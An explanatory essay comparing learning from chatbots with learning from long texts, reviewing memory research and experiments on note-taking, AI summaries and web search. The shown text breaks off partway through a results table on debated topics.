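# Learning from chatbots and learning from long texts: what is retained, what is understood, and how much depends on use

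## What is being compared and how learning is measured

A chatbot is a program built on a large language model that answers questions in conversation. A long-form text is a continuous written work, from a long article to a book, whose author has chosen the content and its order. Many people now use chatbots such as ChatGPT to learn things they would once have looked up in long-form texts. The US college Dartmouth (2026) surveyed 1,003 American college students in September 2026, weighting the answers to represent the country, and found that 61% use AI to explain difficult concepts. It is an open question whether people who learn this way remember and understand less than readers do. If they do, it is also disputed whether the cause is the chatbot or how people use it.

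### One hour, two ways of learning

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each spend an hour learning how the heart works. Ruth reads a long textbook chapter on the circulatory system. Daniel asks a chatbot how the heart pumps blood, reads the answer, and then asks follow-up questions, such as what a valve is and why a heart attack hurts. The two activities differ in at least five ways.

| What differs | Ruth's chapter | Daniel's chatbot |
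|---|---|---|
| Who selects the content | The author, who covers things Ruth would not have thought to ask about | Daniel, through his questions, and the chatbot, through what it puts in each answer |
| Who orders it | The author | Mostly Daniel, since each answer follows his latest question |
| How compressed it is | Thousands of words, with examples and repetition | Usually a few paragraphs per question |
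| Who joins the pieces | The author in part; Ruth has to connect an early page with a late one | The chatbot within an answer; Daniel across answers |
| Whether anyone answers back | No | Yes, at once |

The order in which material is explained matters more than it may seem. Kintsch and Rawson's *Comprehension*, a survey of research on how people understand text, uses the example of an instructional text about the heart. Its headings cover the heart's location, structure and valves, then the branching blood vessels, and finally the circulation of the blood. The heartbeat comes at the very end, after the reader has met every part involved in it. Daniel started with the pumping, so he may have to go back to learn about the chambers, and he may never find out that blood travels in two separate loops because he did not know to ask. But he can clear up a confusion as soon as he has it, whereas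 Ruth can only reread the page.

These are tendencies, and either learner could depart from them. Daniel could ask for a five-thousand-word explanation in textbook order, and Ruth could use the index to jump around her chapter. Most students also do some of both. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) asked 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates how they combine AI with traditional sources such as textbooks, webpages and lecture notes. About 37% lean more on AI, but only 8% mostly use AI and rarely use the traditional sources.

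If a hundred people like Ruth beat a hundred people like Daniel on a test, any of the five differences could be the reason. The chance to ask questions might help Daniel while the compression hurts him, and the scores would show only the combined effect. A study that changes all five at once can still help a student who wants to know what to expect from the two activities as people ordinarily do them, but it cannot show which of the differences mattered or what to change.

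To find that out, a researcher has to vary one thing and keep the rest the same. One way would be to give a third person Daniel's whole conversation as a printed text, so that they get the same content in the same order but cannot ask anything. If Daniel still does better, the conversation probably made the difference. The comparison is still imperfect, because the answers fit the gaps in Daniel's knowledge better than those in the third person's. Study time also has to be the same. Ruth and Daniel each had an hour, but a study that lets people stop when they feel finished may compare a long session with a short one.

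### Four things a test can look for

Retention is what a learner can still recall or recognise after a delay. Pan and Bjork (2020) have in mind delays of weeks, months and years. A retention question for Ruth and Daniel might be, *What do we call the openings between the upper and lower chambers of the heart?* Someone who remembers a single sentence can answer it.

Comprehension is the ability to connect parts of the material and draw inferences from it. One question that would test this is "Why can a leaking valve on the left side of the heart make a person short of breath?" The learner has to combine what they know about valves with the fact that blood from the lungs returns to the left side of the heart, and infer that a leak there can back blood up towards the lungs.

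Psychologists explain the gap between these two kinds of question by distinguishing two layers of memory for a text. Kintsch and Rawson use the term textbase for the meaning the text expresses, statement by statement and topic by topic. A situation model is the reader's mental picture of what the text describes, built from the text and from prior knowledge. In their simplest example, a turtle sits on a log and a fish swims under the log. Readers know immediately that the turtle is above the fish, although the text doesn't say so, because they have pictured the scene.

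Kintsch and Rawson discuss two sentences about the heart from their instructional text, which explain that blood flows down from the upper chambers to the lower ones through valves that open one way, like trapdoors. A reader with a sound textbase could recite those sentences and say that they were about valves. To work out how the heart behaves, the reader also needs to know the layout of the chambers, either from earlier pages or from prior knowledge. A researcher could test the reader's situation model by asking, *"The lower chamber squeezes while the valve above it is stuck open. Where does the blood go?"* Some of it goes back up, and a reader with the right picture can more or less see this happening. Because a situation model is in the learner's head, researchers can only infer it from answers to questions like this.

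Transfer is using what one has learned on a new kind of problem. Pan and Bjork contrast it with knowledge that works only in situations resembling the original lesson. To test transfer after a chapter on circulation, one could ask, *Where would you put one-way valves in a hand pump that lifts water from a well?* The pump needs one valve where water enters the chamber and one where it leaves, just as each of the heart's lower chambers has a valve at its entrance and exit. The chapter is unlikely to cover hand pumps, so readers would have to apply what they learned about the heart.

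The format of a test affects whether it measures the textbase or the situation model. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, suggest that multiple-choice, true/false and fill-in-the-blank questions are often better suited to the textbase, and essays and open short answers to the situation model. They also note that the textbase fades from memory faster, so a multiple-choice test given right after the hour ends may mainly measure what will be forgotten first. Daniel could match Ruth on such a test and do much worse than her on the question about breathlessness, or the other way round. A claim that chatbot users "learn less" is therefore incomplete until we know which kind of question they do worse on.

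### Performance is not learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), the standard source on the distinction between the two, reviews decades of research on memory and physical skills. It defines learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour, of the kind that support long-term retention and transfer. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards, and it may be temporary. The review concludes that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning, and that people often learn most in the conditions where they make the most errors during practice. Students who cram, for example, may do well on a test the next morning but remember little a month later.

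Chatbots add a second way for a score to be misleading, because the learner may still have access to the tool when the researcher measures learning. Assisted performance is how well someone does a task with the tool available. If Daniel writes an excellent page on heart valves with the chatbot open, the page is evidence of what he and the chatbot can do together. An employer may care about exactly that, but it doesn't show what Daniel could write by himself.

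To measure learning in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense, a test has to come after a delay and be taken without help. A test taken alone five minutes after the session removes the chatbot but leaves no time for forgetting. A take-home essay due a month later allows time for forgetting, but the student may write it with the chatbot. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, argue that research on AI in education has paid too little attention to these requirements, and ask for retention tests, transfer tests and delayed recall.

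### Random assignment and effect size

Surveys cannot settle whether chatbots change how much people learn, because people choose their own methods. Those who pick the long chapter may be keener readers or already know more biology, and so would have scored higher with either method. Random assignment avoids this problem by using something like a coin toss to decide who reads and who uses the chatbot. The groups are then alike on average in prior knowledge, motivation and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a difference in scores too large to be due to chance must come from what the groups did. But random assignment does not separate the effects of the five differences in the table, because the groups' activities still differ in all five ways at once.

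Researchers usually report the size of a difference as an effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical individual's score lies from the average of their group:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

In an invented example, 30 readers and 30 chatbot users take a 20-question test a week after studying. The readers average 14 and the chatbot users 12, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups, so *d* = (14 − 12) / 4 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader does better than about 69% of the chatbot users. Many chatbot users still score higher than many readers. If the scores were more tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of 2, the same two-point gap would give a *d* of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results from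 a 20-question test with results from a 100-mark exam.

An effect size from a small study is also imprecise. With thirty people per group, a measured *d* of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to about 1 (the 95% confidence interval). So one experiment of this size could not distinguish a large advantage for reading from almost none.

How much a large effect size reveals about learning depends on the test used. Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled 69 studies of how ChatGPT and similar tools affect student learning. The average effect on academic performance was 0.7, measured as Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples. Yan and colleagues think this figure probably reflects success at the immediate task, and the test conditions give grounds for that suspicion. According to *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog post on how researchers measure learning, nine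 of the 51 studies behind the performance estimate let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they allowed it, and only nine clearly prohibited it. The scores in the first two groups, 42 studies in all, may therefore partly reflect ChatGPT's help.

### The argument that chatbots harm learning

The worry about chatbots can be set out as four steps, with a fifth claim that goes further.

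1. Lasting, connected knowledge depends on mental work that the learner does.
2. A chatbot's answer does part of the work that a long text leaves to the reader.
3. Users do not put equivalent work back.
4. So they learn less.
5. The tool, and not the way people use it, is to blame.

Yan and colleagues accept that generative AI can make a task less demanding, but they warn that handing too much of the task to AI risks reducing the active thinking that retention and transfer depend on.

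The idea that learners must do the work themselves fits the account of situation models. Part of any such model comes from the learner's prior knowledge, and no author or chatbot can make the connections for the learner. But some effort probably teaches very little. Ruth may spend ten minutes hunting for the right page, or untangling a badly written sentence, without understanding the heart any better. The argument therefore holds only if the effort chatbots save is the kind that builds knowledge. Cognitive load theory also gives a reason to expect some benefit from chatbots. It treats working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, as the main limit on learning, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that on this view handing part of a task to AI can free capacity for the rest.

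Whether a chatbot connects more ideas for the learner than a book does depends partly on the book. When Daniel asks why a leaking valve makes people breathless, the answer connects the valve to the lungs for him. Ruth has to make that connection herself unless her textbook's author has already made it, as good textbook authors often do. The difference is therefore one of degree, and it could be small.

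The claim that users do not make up for the work a chatbot saves them is about behaviour, so it may be true of only some people. Daniel could close the window and explain the heartbeat aloud, or ask the chatbot to test him. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, one student commented that quick summaries of dense readings saved hours and left more room for critical analysis. Another was pleased to spend less time on textbooks and have a better social life. If both descriptions are accurate, the first student made up for at least some of the saved work and the second did not. We can't tell from these comments how many students resemble each of them.

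The conclusion that chatbot users learn less also depends on what they are compared with. It is most plausible if Daniel, who uses a chatbot, is compared with Ruth, who reads attentively for an hour. If Ruth skims, her advantage may shrink or vanish, and if Daniel would otherwise have read nothing, he has probably gained from the chatbot.

None of this shows that the tool is to blame. If anything, the third step suggests the opposite, because it attributes the loss to something users fail to do. Defending the fifth claim would require showing that the loss persists however people use the chatbot, or that its design leads most of them to use it in a way that causes the loss. Yan and colleagues recommend that teachers get students to evaluate AI output critically and mix its feedback with problems they solve unaided, which makes sense only if the way people use the tool changes what they learn.

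## Passive and active learning

The argument that chatbots harm learning starts from the claim that lasting, connected knowledge depends on the learner's own mental work. Psychologists began testing versions of this claim decades before chatbots existed, mostly with word lists and short passages. Their results support it, provided the work is of the right kind and the learner can do it.

### Work that improves memory

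In 1972 the psychologists Fergus Craik and Robert Lockhart proposed that memories are largely a by-product of how people process information. In their account, called levels of processing, noticing how a word looks or sounds is shallow processing, thinking about what it means is deep processing, and deeper processing leaves a longer-lasting memory. Craik and Tulving (1975), in *Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory*, tested this in ten experiments. They showed people a series of words and asked a question about each, such as whether it appeared in capital letters, rhymed with another word, or would fit into a particular sentence. In a surprise memory test afterwards, people remembered the words best when the question had been about meaning.

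Effort alone did not produce the effect. In one experiment, people took longer to answer a laborious question about a word's pattern of consonants and vowels than an easy question about meaning, but they remembered the word less well afterwards. Ruth's ten minutes of hunting for the right page would be effort of this kind. Depth is hard to measure, though, so the idea works better for comparing a rhyme with a sentence than for deciding whether Ruth's chapter or Daniel's conversation involves more thought about the heart.

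People also remember information better if they produce it themselves. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave people a rule, a word and the first letter of an answer. Given "synonym", "rapid" and "f", for example, they had to come up with "fast". For comparison, people read the two words together. In all five experiments, they remembered the words they had generated better than the words they had read, whether they were tested on recognition or recall. The benefit did not extend to the word that prompted the answer. Working out one answer about heart valves should therefore help Daniel remember that answer, but not necessarily anything else on his screen. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) describe the effect as robust but found that a common design, in which the same people generate some words and read others, exaggerates it, partly because people pay the two kinds of word different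 amounts of attention.

Trying to recall a text helps too, even if nobody tells the learner what they got wrong. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read two passages, one on the sun (256 words) and one on sea otters (275 words). Each student then reread one passage and wrote down everything they could remember from the other. In another experiment, 180 students spent four periods on a single passage, mixing reading and recall in different proportions. The table gives the share of a passage's 30 ideas that students recalled in a final test.

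| Delay before final test | Read, then read again | Read, then recalled | Read in all four periods | Read in three, recalled in one | Read in one, recalled in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% | – | – | – |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% | 40% | 56% | 61% |

Rereading led to better recall after five minutes but worse recall on every later test. Students who read in all four periods read the passage about 14 times, while those who read in only one period read it three or four times. A week later, the students who had read the most remembered a third less than the other group, although they had expected to remember more.

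Some students had practised writing out the passage from memory, which was also the final test, and Roediger and Karpicke think this match helps explain the result. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence about retention but weaker evidence about comprehension. Recall practice is also not specific to books. Ruth skips it if she goes straight to the next page, as does Daniel if he goes straight to his next question.

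### When a difficulty is desirable

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make study slower and harder but help people retain more. The examples in Bjork and Bjork (2011) are testing oneself instead of looking at the material again, spreading study sessions out, switching between topics instead of finishing one at a time, and varying the conditions of practice.

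Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, explain the benefit by distinguishing two kinds of memory strength. Storage strength is how well someone has learned something, which depends on how many connections it has with other things in memory. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. They theorize that the more easily something comes to mind, the less storage strength a person gains from studying or recalling it. Daniel would therefore gain little from rereading an answer ten seconds after finishing it, while it is still fresh, and more from trying to reconstruct it the next day, when that is harder.

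Many difficulties are undesirable, because a difficulty helps only if it triggers mental processes that support learning. Bjork and Bjork stress that this fails when the learner lacks the knowledge or skill to respond successfully. Tes, a magazine for teachers, gives the example of a student who cannot yet solve quadratic equations reliably and is unlikely to benefit from having them mixed with other kinds of problem, although mixed practice is usually a good technique. Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, adds that success depends on the cues available as well as on prior knowledge. A well-chosen hint might therefore make an otherwise impossible task useful.

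This complicates the case against chatbots. If Ruth doesn't know what an atrium is, she won't understand a paragraph that keeps mentioning atria, and a chatbot that defined the word would remove a difficulty that wasn't helping her learn. But if she knew enough to work out the paragraph herself, she might learn less with the same help.

### What the learner does, with a book or with a chatbot

*The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) provides the most useful way to apply these findings to chatbots. It sorts learning into four modes (passive, active, constructive and interactive) according to what the learner visibly does. "Active" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use of "active learning". The chatbot examples below apply Chi and Wylie's definitions to a tool that did not exist when they wrote.

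| Mode | What the learner does | With a text | With a chatbot | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Takes in information and does nothing further with it | Reads silently | Reads a reply | Isolated facts, which come back only with the right cue |
| Active | Handles the material without adding to it | Underlines or copies sentences | Copies the key lines of a reply | Fuller knowledge, usable on similar problems |
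| Constructive | Produces ideas that go beyond the material | Takes notes in their own words | Works out what a reply implies | Connected knowledge and a chance of transfer |
| Interactive | Exchanges such ideas with a partner who also contributes them | Asks and answers questions with another reader | Disputes replies and builds on them | The deepest understanding, perhaps with new ideas |

Chi and Wylie illustrate isolated facts with a student who had read about how blood clots. She could explain that platelets form a scab over a cut. But when the interviewer asked for her own theory of how a cut heals, she said that the damaged vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it recovers. She had stored the new information as a textbase without connecting it to what she already believed, so her situation model had not changed.

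A learner can be in any of the four modes with any medium. A user who only picks answers from a menu is active in Chi and Wylie's sense, not interactive, even though the software expects a response. A dialogue is interactive only if both partners mostly contribute ideas of their own and take turns often enough to respond to each other. The partner may be a computer. If one partner makes all the substantive contributions and the other says "mm" and "uh-huh", the exchange is not interactive, and the one talking probably learns more.

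Suppose Ruth skims her chapter in ten minutes, looking at the headings and diagrams. She is barely even passive, since a passive learner still pays attention to the material. The next day she reads it properly, with a pencil. She is active while she underlines sentences about valves, and becomes constructive when she writes in the margin something the chapter does not mention, that a stuck valve must make the chamber work harder. Annotation can therefore be active or constructive, and a teacher would have to read the annotations to tell which.

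Daniel has a worksheet that asks why a leaking valve on the left side of the heart makes people breathless. He pastes the question into the chatbot, reads the reply and moves on. Daniel has done little more than a silent reader does, even though the exchange looks like a conversation, because the question came from the worksheet and the inference came from the chatbot. If he had thought of the question himself, Chi and Wylie would count asking it as constructive.

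Now suppose Daniel argues that the lungs should be fine, because the blood has already left them by the time it reaches the leak. The chatbot replies that blood arriving from the lungs now meets a chamber that is already too full, so pressure builds up behind it. Daniel works out that a leak on the right side should make blood back up in the body instead, and asks whether that is why some heart patients have swollen legs. He and the chatbot have each added something and responded to the other, and if they continue this way, the exchange is interactive.

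Chi and Wylie predict that people learn more in each mode than in the one before it, so Daniel arguing should learn more than Ruth with her pencil, who should learn more than Daniel with his worksheet. The strongest test they report is an experiment on materials science from their own laboratory. Students either read a text, read and highlighted it, interpreted a graph of the same information alone, or interpreted the graph with a partner. Learning improved by around 8% to 10% with each step up. But the step from highlighting to interpreting also replaced the text with a graph, which could account for some of the gain. They also cite an experiment in which free-form notes worked better than notes cut and pasted from the text, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the mode.

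Chi and Boucher (2023), in *Applying the ICAP Framework to Improve Classroom Learning*, distinguish physical engagement, which a teacher can see, from cognitive engagement. MIT's *ICAP Table* (2023) warns teachers that the two do not match perfectly. Someone sitting still with a book may be thinking hard, and someone who hands in a summary may have made it by deleting sentences from the text. This mismatch also makes ICAP difficult to refute, because its defenders can always suggest that silent readers who did well were engaging constructively without showing it.

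### Notes against a chatbot in seven English schools

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, compares using a chatbot with taking notes, which is active or constructive depending on the notes. The researchers, from Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft Research, published the experiment online in *Computers & Education* in November 2025. They recruited 405 pupils aged 14 to 15 and analysed results from 344. Most of the others missed the second session or did not finish it.

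Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one about apartheid in South Africa and one about the Cuban Missile Crisis, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. For one passage, every pupil read the text itself with a chatbot's help. For the other, 184 pupils took notes without the chatbot, and 160 had both the chatbot and a notepad. The researchers assigned pupils to these two groups at random. They encouraged all the pupils to read actively, for example by looking for connections between ideas, but did not tell them to expect a test.

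Three days later, pupils took a test with separate questions for literal retention (facts stated in the passage) and comprehension. For free recall, they wrote down whatever they could remember. In the table, a positive *d* means pupils did better with notes, or with notes and the chatbot, than with the chatbot alone.

| Test (maximum score) | Notes group: chatbot alone | Notes group: notes alone | *d* | Combined group: chatbot alone | Combined group: chatbot plus notes | *d* |
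|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal retention (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 0.44 | 8.95 | 9.68 | 0.13 |
| Comprehension (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 0.38 | 3.80 | 4.11 | 0.14 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 0.21 | 4.32 | 4.20 | −0.02 |

Kreijkes and colleagues calculated *d* from the spread of pupils' differences in score between the two passages. The usual formula, which uses the spread of the scores themselves, gives similar values here. Notes raised the average literal retention score from 44% to 54%, a difference a teacher would notice. Adding notes to the chatbot helped much less. The benefit only just reached statistical significance for retention and comprehension, and there was no benefit for free recall.

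Copying may partly explain why notes helped so little when pupils also had the chatbot. The researchers measured what share of the three-word sequences in each pupil's notes also appeared in the chatbot's replies. That share was above 70% for about a quarter of the pupils and above 90% for 16%. These pupils had done little of the selecting and rephrasing that makes note-taking useful, so in Chi and Wylie's terms they were active at best. The experiment does not establish that copying caused the lower scores, since pupils who copy may differ in other ways from those who don't.

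In the notes group, 42% of pupils preferred the chatbot, 27% preferred notes, and the rest had no preference or were unsure. They enjoyed the chatbot more, found it easier, reported putting in less effort, and rated it more helpful, despite their scores. In the combined group, half preferred having both and only 16% preferred the chatbot alone. The most common reason those 16% gave was that it did the work for them.

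Few pupils used the chatbot just to avoid reading. The researchers sorted all 4,929 prompts by type:

| Type of prompt | Number |
|---|---|
| Seeking further information or deeper understanding | 2,265 |
| Asking for a format, a better answer or other handling of the chatbot | 760 |
| Condensing the passage, for example into a summary | 749 |
| Understanding the passage, for example by defining a word | 615 |
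| Irrelevant or off-topic | 501 |
| Help with studying or memorising | 39 |

About 90% of pupils asked for further information at least once. One, for example, asked why Nelson Mandela's release had taken so long. Only 39 prompts asked for something like a quiz or a memory aid, so hardly anyone used the chatbot for the recall practice that worked well for Roediger and Karpicke's students.

The prompts do not show why the chatbot users scored lower. One explanation is that pupils asked good questions but merely read the answers. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that pupils may have treated the chatbot mainly as a knowledgeable source, but the prompts do not show what pupils did with the replies. The other explanation is that the chatbot users learned different things. Hofman, one of the researchers, points out in *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning*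 that the test covered only what was in the passages. A pupil who spent five minutes on Mandela's life got no credit for it, while a pupil taking notes spent that time on material that would be tested. Both explanations are plausible, and the second means that the scores probably understate how much the chatbot users learned in total. The scores do show that pupils with the chatbot remembered and understood less of the assigned text, which is what a school would usually test.

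The experiment also had no group that only read, because the researchers had too few pupils and did not want to tire them with a third task. So we know that the chatbot was worse than note-taking, but not whether it was better or worse than only reading the passage. A pupil with the chatbot may well have learned more than a passive reader. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a chatbot reduces what people get from a text.

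The result also may not apply in other settings. The sessions took place between March and July 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date. A newer model would explain things better, but pupils might not do more with the explanations. Pupils had more experience of taking notes than of studying with a chatbot. The passages were shorter than this account of the experiment, and pupils had at least ten minutes for each, so most could have read them several times. The chatbot therefore had little to clarify and no long text to shorten. Hofman also notes that pupils worked under supervision and without distractions. At home, they might use a chatbot quite differently if they were trying to finish quickly.

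### How much help is too much

*More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that varied the amount of AI help people got with note-taking. The 30 participants, recruited at the University of Michigan, had trouble taking notes. Each watched three lecture videos of about ten minutes, with a different level of help for each. With full automation, AI produced structured notes every minute or two. With partial help, it produced a short summary about every 15 seconds. With minimal help, it supplied only a transcript. In every case, people could drag the AI's text into their own notes, edit it, or ignore it and type.

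Right after each video, participants took a test without their notes. They averaged 13.9 points with partial help, about 11.9 with the transcript and 10.3 with full automation. When they could then revise their answers using the notes, full automation still came last, at 12.1 against 15.3 for partial help, so having tidy notes to consult did not make up for what they had missed during the lecture. Participants nevertheless liked full automation best.

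Participants' use of the AI's text fits Chi and Wylie's ranking. They altered 40% of the pieces they dragged into their notes with partial help, but only 8% with full automation. Some said the short summaries made them decide what was relevant and arrange it in their own way. One admitted to zoning out while the automatic notes accumulated.

The transcript gave the least help but produced only the second-highest scores, so less help is not always better. People found it much more tiring to read than the summaries, and one said that deciphering it while keeping up with the lecturer took too much time. This looks like an undesirable difficulty, because coping with the transcript left less effort for the lecture. The short summaries removed that difficulty but still left people to choose and organise the material themselves.

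With only 30 people, the size of these differences is uncertain. There was also no condition without AI, although anyone could ignore it, and ten people did so even when full automation was available. More importantly, the test came minutes after the lecture, a delay at which Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders were still ahead. The three kinds of help might rank differently a week later.

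## Integrating information from several sources

The second step of the argument against chatbots is that a chatbot's answer leaves the reader less to work out than a long text does. This step looks most plausible when the chatbot replaces several texts at once. Someone who uses a search engine has to open several pages and work out how their contents fit together, whereas a chatbot gives one answer with the contents already combined. If readers build a situation model by combining the contents themselves, chatbot users should end up with a poorer one.

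### How a reader joins two sentences

In 1988 the psychologist Walter Kintsch published the construction-integration model, an influential account of how readers build a situation model. Two sentences can illustrate how it works: "The valve was leaking. The patient became breathless."

1. **Wording.** The reader recognises the words and the grammar.
2. **Propositions.** The reader turns the wording into basic statements of meaning, here *the valve leaks* and *the patient is breathless*. "There was a leak in the valve" would give the same proposition as the original sentence.
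3. **Construction.** Each proposition brings related knowledge to mind, whether or not it fits. "Valve" may call up both hearts and taps.
4. **Integration.** Ideas that support each other grow stronger, and ideas that conflict with the rest fade.
5. **Situation model.** The reader is left with a picture of a patient whose heart valve leaks.

Kintsch simulated the integration stage with arithmetic. In a simplified version, each idea has an activation level, which is its strength in the reader's mind. In every round, an idea's new level is its old level, plus the levels of the ideas that support it, minus the levels of those that conflict with it. Negative results count as zero, and dividing all the levels by the highest keeps them between 0 and 1. For example, *the valve leaks* could support both "heart valve" and "tap", while *the patient is breathless* supports only "heart valve", and the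 two meanings conflict.

| Idea | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The valve leaks* | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| *The patient is breathless* | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Heart valve | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Tap | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The tap meaning drops out because it has less support. But the link between breathlessness and heart valves came from the reader's prior knowledge, and without it the two meanings would have had equal support.

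Neither sentence states that the leak caused the breathlessness. A reader who knows how the heart and lungs are connected can infer it, but one who doesn't may be left with two separate facts. If a chatbot writes, "The patient became breathless because the leaking valve made blood back up into the lungs," it helps a beginner who could not have made the inference, but a reader who could have made it loses a chance to generate the idea, and generating ideas tends to help memory.

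The chatbot's sentence is also a text, so its reader still has to go through all five stages. Integration in the broad sense means joining pieces of information to each other and to prior knowledge, and a chatbot can therefore do only part of it for the reader.

In Kintsch's model, readers process a text in short stretches and carry only a few propositions forward to the next, because working memory is small. Readers can connect two facts only if they have both in mind at once. This is easy when the facts are in neighbouring sentences and much harder when one was on a web page they closed twenty minutes ago.

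### What several documents add

Suppose Ruth wants to know whether healthy people should take a daily aspirin to prevent heart attacks. She finds a newspaper article from 2005 that recommends it to most people over 50. A medical guideline from 2022 advises healthy people over 60 not to start, because aspirin can cause bleeding. A manufacturer's page describes good results in people who have already had a heart attack.

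In 1999 the psychologists Charles Perfetti, Jean-François Rouet and Anne Britt extended the idea of a situation model to cases like this. In their account, a good reader of several documents builds a single picture of the subject that draws on all of them. The reader also builds what they called an intertext model, a record of who said what and how the documents relate, for example that one contradicts another. A reader of one textbook chapter can often manage without an intertext model, because the chapter has one author and usually one point of view.

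Ruth has to notice that the newspaper and the guideline disagree, which she may miss if she has forgotten the newspaper by the time she reads the guideline. She also has to remember which claim came from which document, because the dates help explain the conflict and the manufacturer wants to sell aspirin. She then has to find an account that fits all three documents. A reasonable one is that aspirin can be worthwhile after a heart attack, but for healthy older people the risk of bleeding usually outweighs the benefit.

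Daniel's chatbot might give him that conclusion in its first sentence. The conclusion could well be better than the one Ruth would have reached, since many readers never notice such conflicts or believe the last page they read. But Daniel may not learn that there was a disagreement. If he comes across the 2005 article a month later, he has no record of the documents that show why it is out of date.

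In 1999 Jennifer Wiley and James Voss had students learn about Ireland in the first half of the nineteenth century from either a textbook-like chapter or separate sources containing the same information. Students who used the separate sources to write an argument did best on questions that tested understanding through inferences and analogies. Other writing tasks, such as a narrative or a summary, did not bring the same benefit. Separate sources therefore helped when the task gave students a reason to combine them.

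### Web links and summaries in seven experiments

*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on chatbots and web search. It reports seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. Melumad and Yun theorize that people gain shallower knowledge from a summary, even if the facts are the same, because it spares them the work of finding and combining sources.

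In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice. Google users wrote more, used more distinctive phrasing and included more facts. The experiment compares the two tools fairly as people ordinarily use them, but the tools may have given people different information.

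The second experiment, with 1,979 people, removed that difference. Participants could type only one query, and they all received the same gardening facts regardless of what they typed. One group got the facts as a set of linked web pages and the other as a ChatGPT-style summary. The web group still wrote richer advice. Of the seven experiments, this one bears most directly on the second step, because the groups differed mainly in whether the facts came already combined. It doesn't prove that combining the facts helped, because going through several pages takes longer than reading a summary, and the extra time could have helped even people who combined nothing. Participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the experiment tested a summary rather than a conversation.

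People might also take Google more seriously than ChatGPT, so both groups in the third experiment used Google to learn how to lead a healthier life. One group used ordinary search results and the other used AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its links. The pattern was the same as before. A fourth group of participants then rated the advice from the third experiment. Melumad and Yun conclude from the whole series that recipients are less likely to follow advice based on summaries.

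In another version, about 800 people used a ChatGPT that supplied links to its sources. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, only about one in four clicked on any of the links, and users still came away with shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. Because most of them never opened a source, the result is weak evidence of what reading the sources would have done, though it does help show how people behave when checking sources is easy but optional.

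These conclusions depend on advice being a good measure of knowledge. Across the experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, put less thought into their advice and felt less that it was their own. Melumad and Yun interpret this to mean that shallow knowledge made people less invested in their advice, which in turn made the advice thinner. But someone who knew just as much and cared less would also write short, generic advice. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to write down everything they knew. Originality is also a doubtful sign of understanding in a subject like gardening, where the best advice may be the same for everyone.

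Participants wrote their advice straight after the research, so it cannot show what they remembered a week later. Slashdot's *Study Finds LLM Users Have Weaker Understanding After Research* (2025), a news item on an earlier version of the work, mentions that the web group in the second experiment also retained more information. This probably refers to the facts included in the advice, not to what people remembered after a delay. Advice on planting vegetables also requires little inference or transfer. A closed-book test some days later, with questions about why a plant fails in a certain soil, would come closer to measuring what the theory is about.

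An earlier and much smaller experiment used a task that demanded more reasoning. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) randomly assigned 91 university students to use Google or ChatGPT 3.5 to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are a problem and to justify a recommendation. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort but gave weaker justifications. Their recommendations were not significantly more alike than the Google users', whereas Melumad and Yun found that web search led to more varied advice. The students wrote their recommendations soon after the research, so this result too concerns the immediate product. A current chatbot would probably give students better arguments to work with than ChatGPT 3.5 did.

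### No difference on debated topics

Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, found no disadvantage for chatbots, although they had expected one. They randomly assigned 194 people to a search engine or a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and to one of four statements: that bottled water should be banned, that social media is good for society, that more people should be vegetarian, or that school uniforms should be compulsory.

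Participants listed arguments for and against the statement, researched it for as long as they liked, and then listed arguments again. The researchers counted the arguments that appeared only in the second list. They also scored a short explanation of each person's opinion from 0 to 4, with up to two points for coherence and two for the perspectives it mentioned.

| Outcome | Search engine | Chatbot |
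|---|---|---|
| New arguments | 2.58 | 2.77 |
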